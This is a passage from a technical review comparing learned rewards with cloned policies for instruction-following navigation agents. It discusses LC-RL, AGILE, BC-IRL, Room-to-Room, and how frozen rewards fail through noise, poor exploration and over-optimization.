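The clone's action probabilities are therefore the average of the expert's over all states that look the same to the clone. If the right action is to turn left in half of those states and right in the other half, the clone turns left or right at random.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see only one step ahead. A sensible agent walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there. This takes 10 or 28 steps, with an average of 19. The clone moves left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end, which takes 81 steps on average. With a limit of 30 steps, the sensible agent always succeeds and the clone succeeds about one time in ten.

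The cloned policy in the LC-RL experiment was at a greater disadvantage than the one in the corridor. Its network discards the direction of objects, so it may choose at random even when the bowl is visible. The comparison was therefore not fair, even though the two architectures were nearly identical.

The clone nevertheless solved 61.6 percent of the navigation tasks in the training houses, possibly by memorizing places. A particular combination of sofa, lamp and door can identify one spot in one house, and the network can store the right action for that spot and heading. The stored actions are useless in another house, which would also explain the fall to 17.2 percent.

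The network also has no memory of earlier views, because its LSTM processes the words of the command, not the sequence of images. The clone may therefore look into the bathroom, leave, and go back in.

### How well policies can do without a map

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, trained policies for a similar task in SUNCG houses. Their agent had to find one of five types of room, such as a kitchen, without a map of the test houses. The best policy succeeded in 35.8 percent of attempts in 50 unseen houses. It took labelled images and depth information as input and used an LSTM to remember what it had seen.

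This is about twice the clone's success rate on navigation in new houses and close to LC-RL's 39.4 percent, but the figures are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues allowed 100 steps, and their commands named only rooms. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning with the true reward, plus a bonus for getting closer to the target, instead of cloning an expert. Still, the result shows that a policy can do much better than 17.2 percent in unfamiliar SUNCG houses.

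When Wu and colleagues increased the number of training houses from 20 to 200, success fell in the training houses but rose in unseen ones, making the gap much smaller. With 200 houses, policies with an LSTM did considerably better than policies that received only the last five images. Wu and colleagues suggest that so much variety makes it almost impossible for a policy to remember the right action for every situation, so it has to learn more general strategies. Fu and colleagues had fewer than 76 training houses, which may have been too few for a policy to learn how to search.

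Changing the expert can help a cloned policy too. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same navigation model on demonstrations from different experts. The task was to find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as possible in ten unseen scenes. One expert knew where every target was. Another knew only what it had discovered so far and which kinds of room usually contain the target, so it also had to search.

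The expert that knew everything collected more targets itself, but its students did worse. With a budget of 2,000 steps, they found 65.5 percent of the reachable targets, compared with 72.7 percent for students of the expert that had to search. Students of a third expert, which headed for unexplored areas, found 68.5 percent. Because the best expert is not always the best teacher, cloning the optimal policy, as Fu and colleagues did, doesn't give the upper limit of what cloning can achieve.

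### A fairer test

A fair comparison would give both agents the same information about the new house and the same chance to practise there. The result may depend on how much information and practice they get, so the experiment needs three conditions.

| In the new house | Agent with a reward | Agent with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full map, no practice | Plans with the reward | Receives the floor plan and the view from every tile as extra inputs |
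| No map, no practice | Cannot plan, so it must bring a policy from the training houses | Acts at once, using its memory |
| No map, a fixed number of attempts | Learns a policy from the reward | Starts from the cloned policy and improves it |

In the first condition, giving the policy the whole map would equalize the two agents and also remove the imitation gap, because the clone would have the same information as the expert. If a planner with a learned reward still did better, the cause would have to be the difficulty of learning to plan, as Fu and colleagues argue. In the two conditions without a map, the policy should learn from an expert that has to search.

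The third condition is complicated because a policy can improve through practice only if it receives a signal of which attempts went well. If the learned reward provides this signal, the experiment compares two starting points for the same learning process instead of a reward with a policy. The results would still be useful to someone choosing a method.

Other changes would apply in every condition. The policy's network should keep the four views separate and arrange them relative to the agent's heading, so that it can tell left from right. It should also have a memory for earlier views. Both methods should learn from the same demonstrations, and a second version of the clone should use exact action probabilities. Navigation and pick-and-place need separate results, because averaging them hides the clone's complete failure on one of them.

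Three training runs are too few if their results vary much. Ten runs, reported with their spread, would be a reasonable minimum, but more runs can't compensate for having only a few test houses. The experimenter could divide the houses into several groups and repeat the experiment with a different group held out each time, so that every house is used for testing once. Detecting a difference as small as the one between GAIL and LC-RL at three standard errors would take about 600 independent test tasks. Detecting the gap between LC-RL and the original clone would take far fewer, but a better clone would probably narrow that gap.

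### Repeating the experiment

Exact replication is difficult because SUNCG is no longer available. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) reported that its website was down because of a legal dispute, and *3D Semantic Scene Completion* (2021) still described it as unavailable, citing copyright infringement. The interior design company Planner 5D had sued Facebook and Princeton University, whose researchers created SUNCG. According to Law Street Media's *Facebook and Princeton Sued over Allegedly Scraped Data*, the company alleged that the researchers had copied its files without permission, and it asked for infringing copies to be destroyed.

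The case ended with a confidential settlement, and a judge dismissed it on 13 May 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order of Dismissal* (2025). The order does not mention releasing the dataset again. The LC-RL project page does not mention a download of the code or the 1,413 tasks, so even someone with an old copy of SUNCG would have to reconstruct the split between training and test houses.

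Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the comparison. The closest successor, by Zhou and Small, uses a different learning algorithm, buildings and instructions. *Masked IRL* reimplements a version of LC-RL, but for a robot arm and without a cloned policy.

A new experiment could use *3D-FRONT* (2020), a collection of furnished rooms built partly to fill the gap that SUNCG left. Professional designers made its layouts, whereas SUNCG's came from amateurs, so success rates would probably differ from those of 2019 even with identical methods. This difference matters little for testing whether the reward keeps its advantage over a policy with a map and a memory.

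## Reoptimizing the fixed reward when the new house is not mapped

Fu and colleagues also tested their learned reward without giving the agent a map. They replaced the exact planner with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learned each task by trial and error from the frozen reward. In unseen houses, success fell from 36.4 percent to 8.0 percent. The cloned policy had reached 8.5 percent there without any practice, so the learned reward had no advantage over it without the map.

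The DQN had an easier task than a real robot would. Its input was its exact position, its heading and whether it was holding the object, so it didn't have to learn to interpret images. However, it had to learn from scratch in each house.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Regression" is the reward network that learned from the correct scores instead of demonstrations.

| Reward and method | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
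|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL, exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL, DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL, DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Regression, exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression, DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Regression, DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

### Exploration and noise

Without shaping, both rewards led to about the same success rate, although a planner did far better with the regression reward, so the main obstacle was exploration. Fu and colleagues note that an agent moving at random has a tiny chance of receiving the goal reward. Their DQN used epsilon-greedy exploration, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. In an open room, an agent that chooses among the four actions at random typically ends up less than four tiles from its starting point after 30 actions, because many actions don't move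 it and many movements cancel out. It will therefore rarely find a fruit bowl at the other end of the house.

The shaping term guides the agent at every step. Its potential is the optimal value function, so the agent immediately loses reward when it moves away from the best route. With shaping, the regression reward achieved 88 percent of the planner's success in new houses, while LC-RL's reward achieved only 41 percent. Shaping should make exploration easier for both rewards, so the remaining gap suggests a problem with LC-RL's reward itself. Fu and colleagues describe the rewards learned by IRL as "noisy" and suspect that small, spurious variations mislead the DQN.

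With LC-RL's reward, the DQN succeeded at nearly the same rate in training houses and new ones, whereas the planner's success rate fell by almost half in new houses. The DQN's failures therefore came mainly from difficulty in learning the task rather than in recognizing goals among unfamiliar furniture.

The shaped results don't show what an agent could achieve in an unmapped house, because computing the value function requires knowing the house's dynamics. Fu and colleagues included these results to show how hard the learning problem is even with a good reward.

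### A distant goal and a nearby distraction

Suppose the goal is worth 10, the agent can collect it once, and it is ten steps away. Near the starting point, the learned reward wrongly gives 0.1 per step because a cabinet in the hallway resembles kitchen furniture. Over 30 steps with γ = 0.99, the two options are worth:

Goal: 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.0

Cabinet: 0.1 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.6

A planner compares the totals and goes to the goal. It could earn slightly more, about 9.2, by first waiting at the cabinet for 20 steps, but it would still reach the goal in time. Staying at the cabinet for the whole attempt would be better than going straight to the goal only if the cabinet gave at least about 0.35 per step.

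An agent that has never reached the goal can't make this comparison. In its experience, the cabinet is worth 2.6 and everything else is worth nothing, so it learns to stay at the cabinet.

This also makes the goal harder to find later. An agent that acts at random makes a particular sequence of ten moves with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose the agent now prefers the cabinet and takes a random action only one time in ten. If every move toward the goal goes against its preference, each has probability 0.1 × 1/4, and the full sequence has probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶. Other routes to the goal improve the odds in both cases, but the agent still explores a much smaller area than before.

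The planner's success depends on the time limit. If the agent could stay at the cabinet forever, the spurious reward would be worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, more than the 9.0 for the goal, and the planner would stay there too.

The same numbers may explain why shaping helped LC-RL's reward so little. If the potential is the value function of the true reward, a step along the shortest route gets a shaping reward of 0, and standing still ten steps from the goal gets a penalty of 0.01 × 9.0 = 0.09. The cabinet's 0.1 would cancel that penalty. Fu and colleagues don't specify whether they computed the value function from the true reward or the learned one. If they used the learned one, the best action in every state would also have given the highest immediate reward, which would make it hard to explain why the DQN did so much worse than the planner.

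### Why training doesn't remove the noise

LC-RL's training does little to correct the cabinet's score. The expert and the computed agent both plan on a complete map and walk past the cabinet to the goal, so they visit nearly the same states and the update is close to zero. Training corrects an error only to the extent that the error would divert an agent with a map, so it can leave errors that divert the DQN, which had no map.

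*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) points out that the usual IRL training objective ignores potential-based shaping, so it does not favour rewards that are easy to learn from. LC-RL's state-only network cannot represent most shaping terms, because they depend on both the current state and the next one. Using only the state helps a reward transfer to new dynamics, but it also limits how much guidance the reward can contain.

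To fix this, they learn the shaping term separately, using an evolution strategy. The program makes many slightly altered copies of a shaping network, trains agents with them, and moves the network's weights toward the copies that led to the fastest learning. On simulated control tasks, new agents needed less training than with earlier methods, both in the original environment and in changed ones.

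This worked better than taking the potential from the value estimates of a well-trained agent. Sapora and colleagues suggest that those estimates are accurate only in states a good agent visits, while a beginner needs guidance in other states. The best route through a new house depends on its layout, so even an evolved potential could give only general hints there, such as that a fruit bowl is likely to be near a stove.

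### Rewards that guide only along demonstrated routes

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy training overfits the reward to the states the expert visited. In their simplest test, a point moves across a plane to a goal in the centre, and each of the four demonstrations starts from a different corner. AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine, learns an X-shaped reward that is high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. An agent that starts between the arms of the X therefore gets almost no indication of which way to go.

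The BC-IRL paper froze the learned rewards and trained new agents for 5 million steps from starting points outside the training region. The average squared distance from the goal at the end was 0.53 with AIRL's reward, 0.36 with a reward from exact maximum-entropy IRL, the approach closest to LC-RL, and 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward. The first two averages are uncertain because results varied widely across the three runs.

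When AIRL's agent trained for 15 million steps instead, its distance fell to 0.08. AIRL's reward was highest close to the goal, so the agent could eventually find the goal with far more training, whereas a planner with a map would have gone there directly.

BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. In each round, the agent practises and improves its policy slightly on the current reward. The program then compares the new policy's actions with the expert's, and changes the reward so that the same kind of improvement would have brought them closer together. For one demonstrated action, the gradient is

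dL/dψ = 2(π(s) − a) × dπ(s)/dψ.

Here ψ is one weight of the reward network, π(s) is the updated policy's action, and a is the expert's. The last factor is how much the policy's action would have changed per unit increase in ψ. Suppose the expert moves 1.0 toward the goal, the policy moves only 0.2, and raising ψ by one unit would have lengthened the policy's move by 0.1. The gradient is 2 × (−0.8) × 0.1 = −0.16, so gradient descent raises ψ.

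The agent explores during training, so the reward also has to guide it in places the expert never visited. In a 2D task, BC-IRL learned a reward that increases toward the goal from every direction.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target. The training targets were inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the test targets were inside larger cubes. The table gives success rates in percent. Agents with a transferred reward trained a new policy in the test setting, while transferred policies were not trained there.

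| What transferred | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from BC-IRL | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| Reward from AIRL | 96 | 94 | 34 |
| Policy from BC-IRL | 94 | 70 | 48 |
| Policy from AIRL | 89 | 57 | 38 |
| Policy from cloning | 86 | 56 | 35 |
| Policy from GAIL | 88 | 58 | 37 |

AIRL's reward was far better than its policy with the 40-centimetre cube but no better with the largest cube, even though reoptimizing the reward involved practice. Whether a reward transfers better than a policy can therefore depend on how much the new situation differs from the demonstrations.

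Starting from the old policy didn't reliably help either. In a version of the test that excluded the training region, AIRL's policy succeeded 74 percent of the time with the smallest cube. Fine-tuning it on AIRL's frozen reward lowered its success rate to 5 percent, although a policy trained from scratch on the same reward reached 100 percent.

BC-IRL's advantage was much smaller when Szot and colleagues put an obstacle in the plane. The average distance was 0.79 with BC-IRL and 0.83 with exact maximum-entropy IRL, too small a difference to mean much given the spread between runs. In the same test, a handwritten reward that rewarded progress toward the goal throughout worked better than BC-IRL's learned reward. Another that rewarded only reaching the goal failed, much as the DQN failed with the regression reward.

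### Rewarding goal states

AGILE, the adversarial method that did poorly in LC-RL's houses, comes from Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. They designed its reward model to recognize what an instruction requires, separately from how to do it. The model is a classifier D that receives an instruction and an image of the current state. Its positive examples are instructions with images of completed tasks, such as a red circle directly above a blue square. Its negative examples are states the policy visits while attempting an instruction. The reward is

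r = 1 if D(instruction, state) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold removes weak noise. For example, if D outputs 0.1 for a cabinet, the agent gets no reward for staying beside it. But if D outputs 0.6, the agent gets as much reward there as at the true goal.

As the policy improves, it reaches more true goals, which the classifier receives as negative examples. AGILE therefore discards the highest-scoring 75 percent of the policy's states. When Bahdanau and colleagues discarded fewer, performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million training steps.

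Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in a grid of five by five tiles with coloured blocks and 990 possible instructions. The agents succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. When the researchers withheld a tenth of the instructions from training, the agents did equally well on those.

They made all red squares immovable to test whether the reward model was still useful after the environment changed. Almost every instruction remained possible, but some old solutions no longer worked. On instructions involving a red square, the unchanged policy's success rate fell from 98 to 52 percent. Fine-tuning the policy with the frozen reward model raised the success rate to 69.3 percent.

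The reward model helped the agent recover about 17 of the 46 percentage points it had lost. The remaining shortfall could come from errors in the reward model, too little practice, or the few impossible instructions. The cause is unclear without a comparison that fine-tuned the policy on the true reward. The test is also much easier than moving to a new house, because the images looked the same as before and the agent had only 25 tiles to explore.

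During the first 20 million steps, the classifier had a false positive rate of 20 to 50 percent, depending on how many negative examples it discarded. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistakes helped the agent by giving it easier goals at first.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion about false positives. It studied rewards from vision-language models, which measure how well images or video match a text. In an experiment with artificial errors, false positives lowered the agent's final score more than false negatives did. Agents with rewards from vision-language models often did worse than agents given only a bonus for exploring.

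The disagreement may arise because AGILE corrects its false positives. If the agent keeps visiting a state that wrongly earns a reward, the state becomes a negative example and the classifier can learn to reject it. A frozen reward is never corrected, so the agent can collect the same unearned reward indefinitely.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

Even in an unchanged environment, a reward that has just produced a good agent may fail to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) distinguish the sampler, which learns alongside the reward, from the relearner, which trains from scratch on the finished, frozen reward. They learned rewards from simulated preferences between pairs of trajectory segments, not from demonstrations, so their results are only indirect evidence about IRL.

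On the Half-Cheetah running task, they varied the sampler's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. They found that more practice made the samplers better and the relearners worse. They suggest that a skilled sampler produces mostly good runs, so the reward network gets few examples of the clumsy movements a beginner makes. They trained ten rewards for each amount of practice and five relearners on each reward, so the trend is fairly convincing for this task.

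Sapora and colleagues found the same problem with modern IRL methods, whose rewards consistently failed to train good new agents, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. These methods improve the policy only slightly between reward updates, so they never train an agent from scratch on the final reward. LC-RL solves each sampled task completely before every update, which probably helps explain why planning with its final reward worked in the training houses. Sapora and colleagues improved retraining by combining several reward networks, resetting the policy at random and using a more stable training objective.

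A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues shows how errors in a learned reward can lead an exact planner to a bad policy. In a grid of 20 by 20 tiles, a wall with a narrow gap separates two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in one of them. The samplers mostly stayed in that room, so the reward networks had little data about the other room and sometimes gave it very high scores. An exact solver then computed the relearner's policy. With a single reward network, many relearners did much worse than their samplers, and some earned almost nothing.

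Averaging the scores of five networks fixed this, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. For example, suppose one network gives an unfamiliar tile a score of 12 and the other four correctly give it −1. The average is 1.6, well below the 10 that the agent can earn in the right room.

Large errors of this kind affect planners and learners differently from the cabinet's small error. A planner heads immediately for a false reward of 12 in a remote corner, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error may never find it. If the agent does find it, further training raises its score on the learned reward while its true performance falls, which is known as over-optimization.

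A low training error doesn't rule this out. Suppose a reward is correct on the 999 tiles in the training data but gives 12 instead of 0 on one tile that the data omit. The training error is zero, and the average error over all 1,000 tiles is 0.012. But if the true goal is worth 10, a planner may go to the wrong tile and stay there. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is then as large as if it had ignored the goal.

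Many theoretical studies of reward transfer, including the one by Villin and colleagues, assume exact planning, so they detect only errors that would mislead a planner. They miss the cabinet problem because it traps a learner without misleading an exact planner.

### Four checks for a fixed reward

A designer can test for these problems in a mapped house that was not in the reward's training data. The designer can first plan exactly with the learned reward, under the real task's time limit. If the planner ends up in the wrong place, more practice won't help, because the reward itself favours the wrong behaviour.

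The next check is to plot the reward on the floor plan, including tiles the expert never visited. Fu and colleagues did this for several tasks and found small artifacts in the rewards from both IRL and GAIL, while regression produced cleaner rewards. Tasks that involve moving an object need two plots, one for before the agent picks it up and one for after. Isolated high spots away from the goal matter most. In the cabinet example, a planner can tolerate a reward of up to about 0.35 per step at such a spot, but even 0.1 can trap a learner.

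The third check is to train several agents from scratch on the frozen reward and the same number on the true reward, giving both groups the same amount of practice. The agents trained on the true reward show whether exploration alone is too difficult.

| Planner with the learned reward | Learner with the true reward | Learner with the learned reward | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Fails | The reward favours the wrong behaviour |
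| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Exploration |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Small spurious rewards or too little guidance |

The DQN results for LC-RL lack this control because Fu and colleagues reported results for the regression reward but not the true one. The regression reward is a reasonable substitute, since it works well with a planner.

During this training, the designer should also carry out the fourth check by recording true success alongside the learned reward. If the learned reward rises while success stays flat or falls, the agent is exploiting an error in the reward. A program can measure success in a simulator, but a person has to label some of the attempts when the robot is real.

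*VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge from 16 video frames whether a robot had completed its task. The model's yes-or-no answers classified too many failures as successes, so the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. When checked against human labels for 40 trajectories, this threshold produced substantially fewer false positives.

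Forty trajectories can reveal a serious problem but can't rule out a moderate one. If 20 of them are failures and the reward model rejects all 20, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The source of the trajectories also matters. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often gave rewards before the robot had finished its task. A search for better instruction wording, using three expert demonstrations per task, eliminated the false positives on those demonstrations. A new agent may make mistakes that no expert demonstration contains, so the labelled attempts should include some by agents trained on the reward.

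If a check reveals an error, the designer may be able to correct the reward instead of replacing it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a flawed reward, collect preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and use them to learn a correction that is added to the reward. Where the original reward ranked two trajectories wrongly, they bias the correction toward lowering the worse one's score rather than raising the better one's, because agents usually exploit rewards that are too high.

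In tests on handwritten rewards, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward from scratch. With LC-RL, the cloned policy could serve as the reference. A person who sees one agent waiting beside the cabinet and another walking toward the kitchen can easily choose between them, and a correction of −0.1 to the reward near the cabinet would be enough. The agent would still have to explore to find the fruit bowl.

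## Human-written route instructions in photographed buildings

LC-RL's commands followed templates that named only a goal, and its houses were computer-generated. People giving directions in a real building often describe a route. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), Anderson, Wu and colleagues collected such directions for Room-to-Room (R2R), a benchmark that uses photographs of 90 real buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches.

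The photographs are 360-degree panoramas taken from viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart. An average building has 117 viewpoints. The agent moves by choosing a neighbouring one. To create a task, Anderson and colleagues computed the shortest path between two viewpoints, usually in different rooms, and kept paths of four to six moves. They then paid online workers to write directions. The 7,189 paths average 10 metres, and each has three instructions averaging 29 words. A typical sentence is "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed."

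An attempt succeeds if the agent chooses to stop within three metres of the end point. In the 18 test buildings, people succeeded in 86.4 percent of attempts, and an agent that set off in a random direction succeeded in 13.2 percent.

Anderson and colleagues trained a policy by imitation in 61 buildings and compared two procedures. In teacher forcing, the agent moves along the expert's path and learns the expert's next action. In student forcing, it chooses its own moves and learns the next step of the shortest path from wherever it is. Student forcing reduces compounding error because the agent also learns to recover from mistakes. However, like LC-RL, it needs a map of every training building, since a program must compute the right action at places the expert never visited.

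Student forcing raised the success rate from 27.1 to 38.6 percent in the training buildings, but only from 19.6 to 21.8 percent in 11 unseen buildings. Compounding error was therefore not the main difficulty in the unseen buildings. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned links between words and images that were specific to the training buildings.

### Why the reward needs a memory

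Route instructions cause a problem for a reward that depends only on the current view. Suppose the instruction is "walk past the couch, then turn left", and two routes lead to the same spot in a hallway, one past the couch and the other through the kitchen. The final view is the same, so both routes earn the same reward for it.

Adding a reward of 2 for the view of the couch ranks the correct route higher, at 12 to 10, but introduces new errors. An agent that waits by the couch for 20 steps collects 40. Without discounting, an agent that visits the hallway before the couch also gets 12, even though that order is wrong.

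The solution is to add a memory to the state. Let m be 0 until the agent has passed the couch and 1 from then on, and let the reward for a view o be

r(o, m) = 10 if o is the view from the end point and m = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The route through the kitchen now earns nothing, and neither does waiting by the couch. An agent that reaches the hallway too early has to go back to the couch first. The reward still depends only on the state, but the state now includes part of the route.

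If the agent must pass k landmarks in order, m needs k + 1 values. Four landmarks would increase the number of states in a house from 800 (200 tiles times four headings) to 4,000, which an exact planner can still handle. Knowing which landmarks to track is harder. The program isn't told, so it has to work that out from the instructions or remember everything.

R2R tests route-following less than its instructions suggest. Anderson and colleagues check only where the agent stops, because many instructions don't specify a path. *PRET* (2024) also points out that every R2R path is the shortest one, so an agent that guesses the destination and walks straight there will usually follow the described route anyway. The route still matters when an instruction identifies the destination only by how to get there. For example, one worker wrote "Go into the first room on your left", and the view inside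 an office doesn't show whether it was the first room on the left.

Later benchmarks test more directly whether an agent follows the described route. Room-for-Room joins two R2R paths end to end, so an agent can no longer assume the shortest path is correct (*Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, 2021). *Room-Across-Room* (2020) introduced RxR, which has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Its paths are longer than R2R's and are not always the shortest way to the goal. *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) criticizes the usual success measures for ignoring the path. One alternative it lists is normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW), which compares the agent's route with the reference route point by point and in order.

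### An adversarial reward and an instruction generator

Zhou and Small describe their method as the first IRL algorithm to work with human-written instructions in a realistic visual environment. In their system, the state is a list of numbers in which an LSTM summarizes all the views since the start of the attempt. They trained the LSTM as part of an ordinary policy learned by behavioral cloning, then froze it. The reward can therefore depend on the route, but only on what the LSTM retained. The LSTM doesn't receive the instruction, so it has to record a couch whether or not the instruction mentions one.

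The training method is AIRL, with the instruction as an extra input to both the reward g and the shaping term h. An attention mechanism gives each word i a weight αᵢ based on how well the word matches the current state. The networks receive the weighted sum Σ αᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the vector that represents word i. For example, "couch" can get most of the weight while the agent is facing the couch, and "left" can get most of it at the next corner.

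Because g takes the action as an input, training may produce a reward that just repeats the policy. Zhou and Small also train the policy with soft actor-critic, which Zhang and colleagues later found to produce rewards that transfer poorly. Neither choice matters much if the agent uses only its learned policy in the new building, as it did in Zhou and Small's main test.

Without further additions, this method was barely better than cloning. Most of the improvement came from another network, which takes a route and writes an instruction for it. This generator also receives random numbers, so it can describe the same route in several ways. Zhou and Small trained it on the demonstrations and then used it as follows:

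- Each expert route gets two additional instructions.
- Each route that the policy takes during training gets an instruction describing where the agent actually went. The pair then counts as a correct example for the classifier.
- The policy practises generated instructions as well as human ones.

For example, the policy may receive directions to a bedroom and end up at a bathroom sink. The generator writes directions to the sink, and the failed attempt becomes a demonstration of how to get there.

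These uses depend on one another. In the training buildings, success on new instructions was 44.9 percent without the generator and 53.0 percent with all its uses. Using the generator only to produce instructions for practice lowered success to 39.9 percent, because the reward was unreliable for those instructions. Using it only to relabel the policy's routes lowered success to 42.7 percent. Generated instructions then appeared only in the correct examples, so the classifier gave them a high reward whatever the agent did. Combining relabelling with either of the other uses added generated instructions to the incorrect examples too, and raised success to about 50 percent.

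### A better policy with the same loss in transfer

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight runs. Both columns use instructions that were absent from training.

| Method | Training buildings | Unseen buildings | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 44.5 | 30.0 | 67% |
| LC-RL with sampled optimization | 35.9 | 21.6 | 60% |
| AGILE | 23.1 | 25.3 | 110% |
| AIRL with attention, no generator | 44.9 | 30.8 | 69% |
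| Full method | 53.0 | 35.7 | 67% |

The policy from Zhou and Small's full method succeeded more often than the clone, by 8.5 points in the training buildings and 5.7 in unseen ones, but both kept 67 percent of their success in transfer. Anderson and colleagues' random agent succeeded about 16 percent of the time in both groups of buildings. Subtracting this from every score lowers the share kept to 52 percent for the full method and 48 percent for the clone, which are still nearly equal.

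The agent didn't use the learned reward in the unseen buildings, because its policy was trained beforehand and wasn't updated there. The experiment compares two ways of training a policy, and doesn't test whether a reward transfers better than a policy.

LC-RL had beaten the clone by 28 points in the simulated houses, but it did worse than the clone in the photographed buildings. Zhou and Small replaced its exact planner with AIRL and soft actor-critic because exact planning was impractical here. Their version of LC-RL also lacked attention over the words, which the clone had. Adding attention raised success in unseen buildings from 21.6 to 30.8 percent, so LC-RL's deficit came from its network rather than from learning a reward. The clone also had a memory and received the direction of each possible move, unlike the clone in the simulated houses.

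The clone didn't train on generated instructions, so it is unclear how much of the full method's 5.7-point lead came from the reward and how much from the extra data. More instructions for the expert's own routes would probably not have helped the clone, since adding only these made no difference to AIRL, but instructions for new routes might have. As an upper bound, Zhou and Small list an earlier system that reached 64.5 percent in unseen buildings. It trained on machine-written instructions for all shortest paths and could look up the best action at every point, which their own method cannot do. They note that without this information, the earlier system's performance falls to the clone's level.

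### Practice in the new buildings

Zhou and Small also trained their agent in the 11 unseen buildings, without any human routes or instructions from there. They first used behavioural cloning to train a policy that ignores instructions and moves as the experts tend to. This policy generated 15,000 routes, and the generator wrote an instruction for each. They then treated these pairs as expert demonstrations and trained the classifier and the instruction-following policy for another million moves. Success rose from 35.7 to 49.1 percent.

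The choice of routes mattered. After practice on 15,000 random routes, the success rate was 34.7 percent, slightly lower than with no practice. This is probably because people ask for routes that lead somewhere, and few random routes do.

The generator worked almost as well in unseen buildings as in familiar ones. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human wording on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.341 to 0.316. It does leave things out. Its directions for a route through a bedroom into a bathroom didn't mention the bedroom.

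In the training buildings, adding 15,000 generated demonstrations raised success only from 53.0 to 53.8 percent. The large gain in unseen buildings therefore probably came from training on those buildings specifically rather than from having more data. The agent had nearly 1,400 routes per building to learn from, a large number for buildings with around a hundred viewpoints.

The program updated the reward along with the policy, so this experiment doesn't test a fixed reward. Two more runs would have shown how much the reward contributed: one with the reward frozen after the training buildings, and one that only cloned the generated demonstrations.

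Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, did keep a learned reward fixed. Their reward, which they call a matching critic, is the probability of reconstructing the instruction L from the whole route τ, adjusted for the instruction's length:

R(τ, L) = p(L | τ)

If the route never passed a couch, the words "past the couch" are improbable and the score should be low. The critic can also account for the order of landmarks, because its input is the whole route. It is an instruction-conditioned reward, but it is learned from demonstrations by supervised learning rather than IRL.

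In the training buildings, Wang and colleagues cloned the demonstrations and then improved the policy by reinforcement learning, using the critic combined with a hand-written reward for getting closer to the target and stopping near it. In unseen buildings, cloning alone succeeded 37.7 percent of the time. Adding the hand-written reward raised this to 40.6 percent, and adding the critic as well raised it to 42.5 percent. All three policies succeeded about 67 percent of the time in the training buildings, so the policies trained with rewards lost less in transfer than the clone, unlike in Zhou and Small's experiment.

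When the agent practised in unseen buildings, it was given instructions but no routes or targets, so only the critic could score its attempts. The policy tried ten routes for each instruction, and the program stored the highest-scoring one for the policy to imitate. The success rate rose from 42.5 to 61.3 percent in the 11 validation buildings and from 43.1 to 60.5 percent in the test buildings. The average path in the test buildings shortened from 15.2 to 9.5 metres.

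This is good evidence that a fixed, learned reward can guide practice in an unfamiliar building. A policy is unlikely to improve much by imitating a random selection of its own routes, so the critic's choices probably account for most of the gain. Practising in the training buildings instead left the success rate in the validation buildings almost unchanged, at 42.8 percent.

A DQN that practised with LC-RL's fixed reward had reached only 8 percent success, but it started from scratch, whereas Wang and colleagues' policy already succeeded on four instructions in ten. If ten attempts at an instruction were independent, at least one would succeed 99.6 percent of the time. Attempts by the same policy resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but the critic often had a correct route to choose from. The agent had brought both a policy and a reward into the new buildings, and the policy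 solved the exploration problem that the DQN had not.

Wang and colleagues' test was easier than Zhou and Small's in one respect, because the agent had already practised the instructions it was tested on. A household robot trained this way would have to try a command ten times before carrying it out for real.

The critic also makes mistakes. It gave 0.53 to a route that reached its goal and 0.54 to one that ended 5.5 metres away because the agent failed to recognize a laundry room. Wang and colleagues report that training with the critic as the only reward was unstable. Using the critic only to pick one of ten complete routes may be safer, since the agent then has fewer opportunities to exploit the critic's errors.

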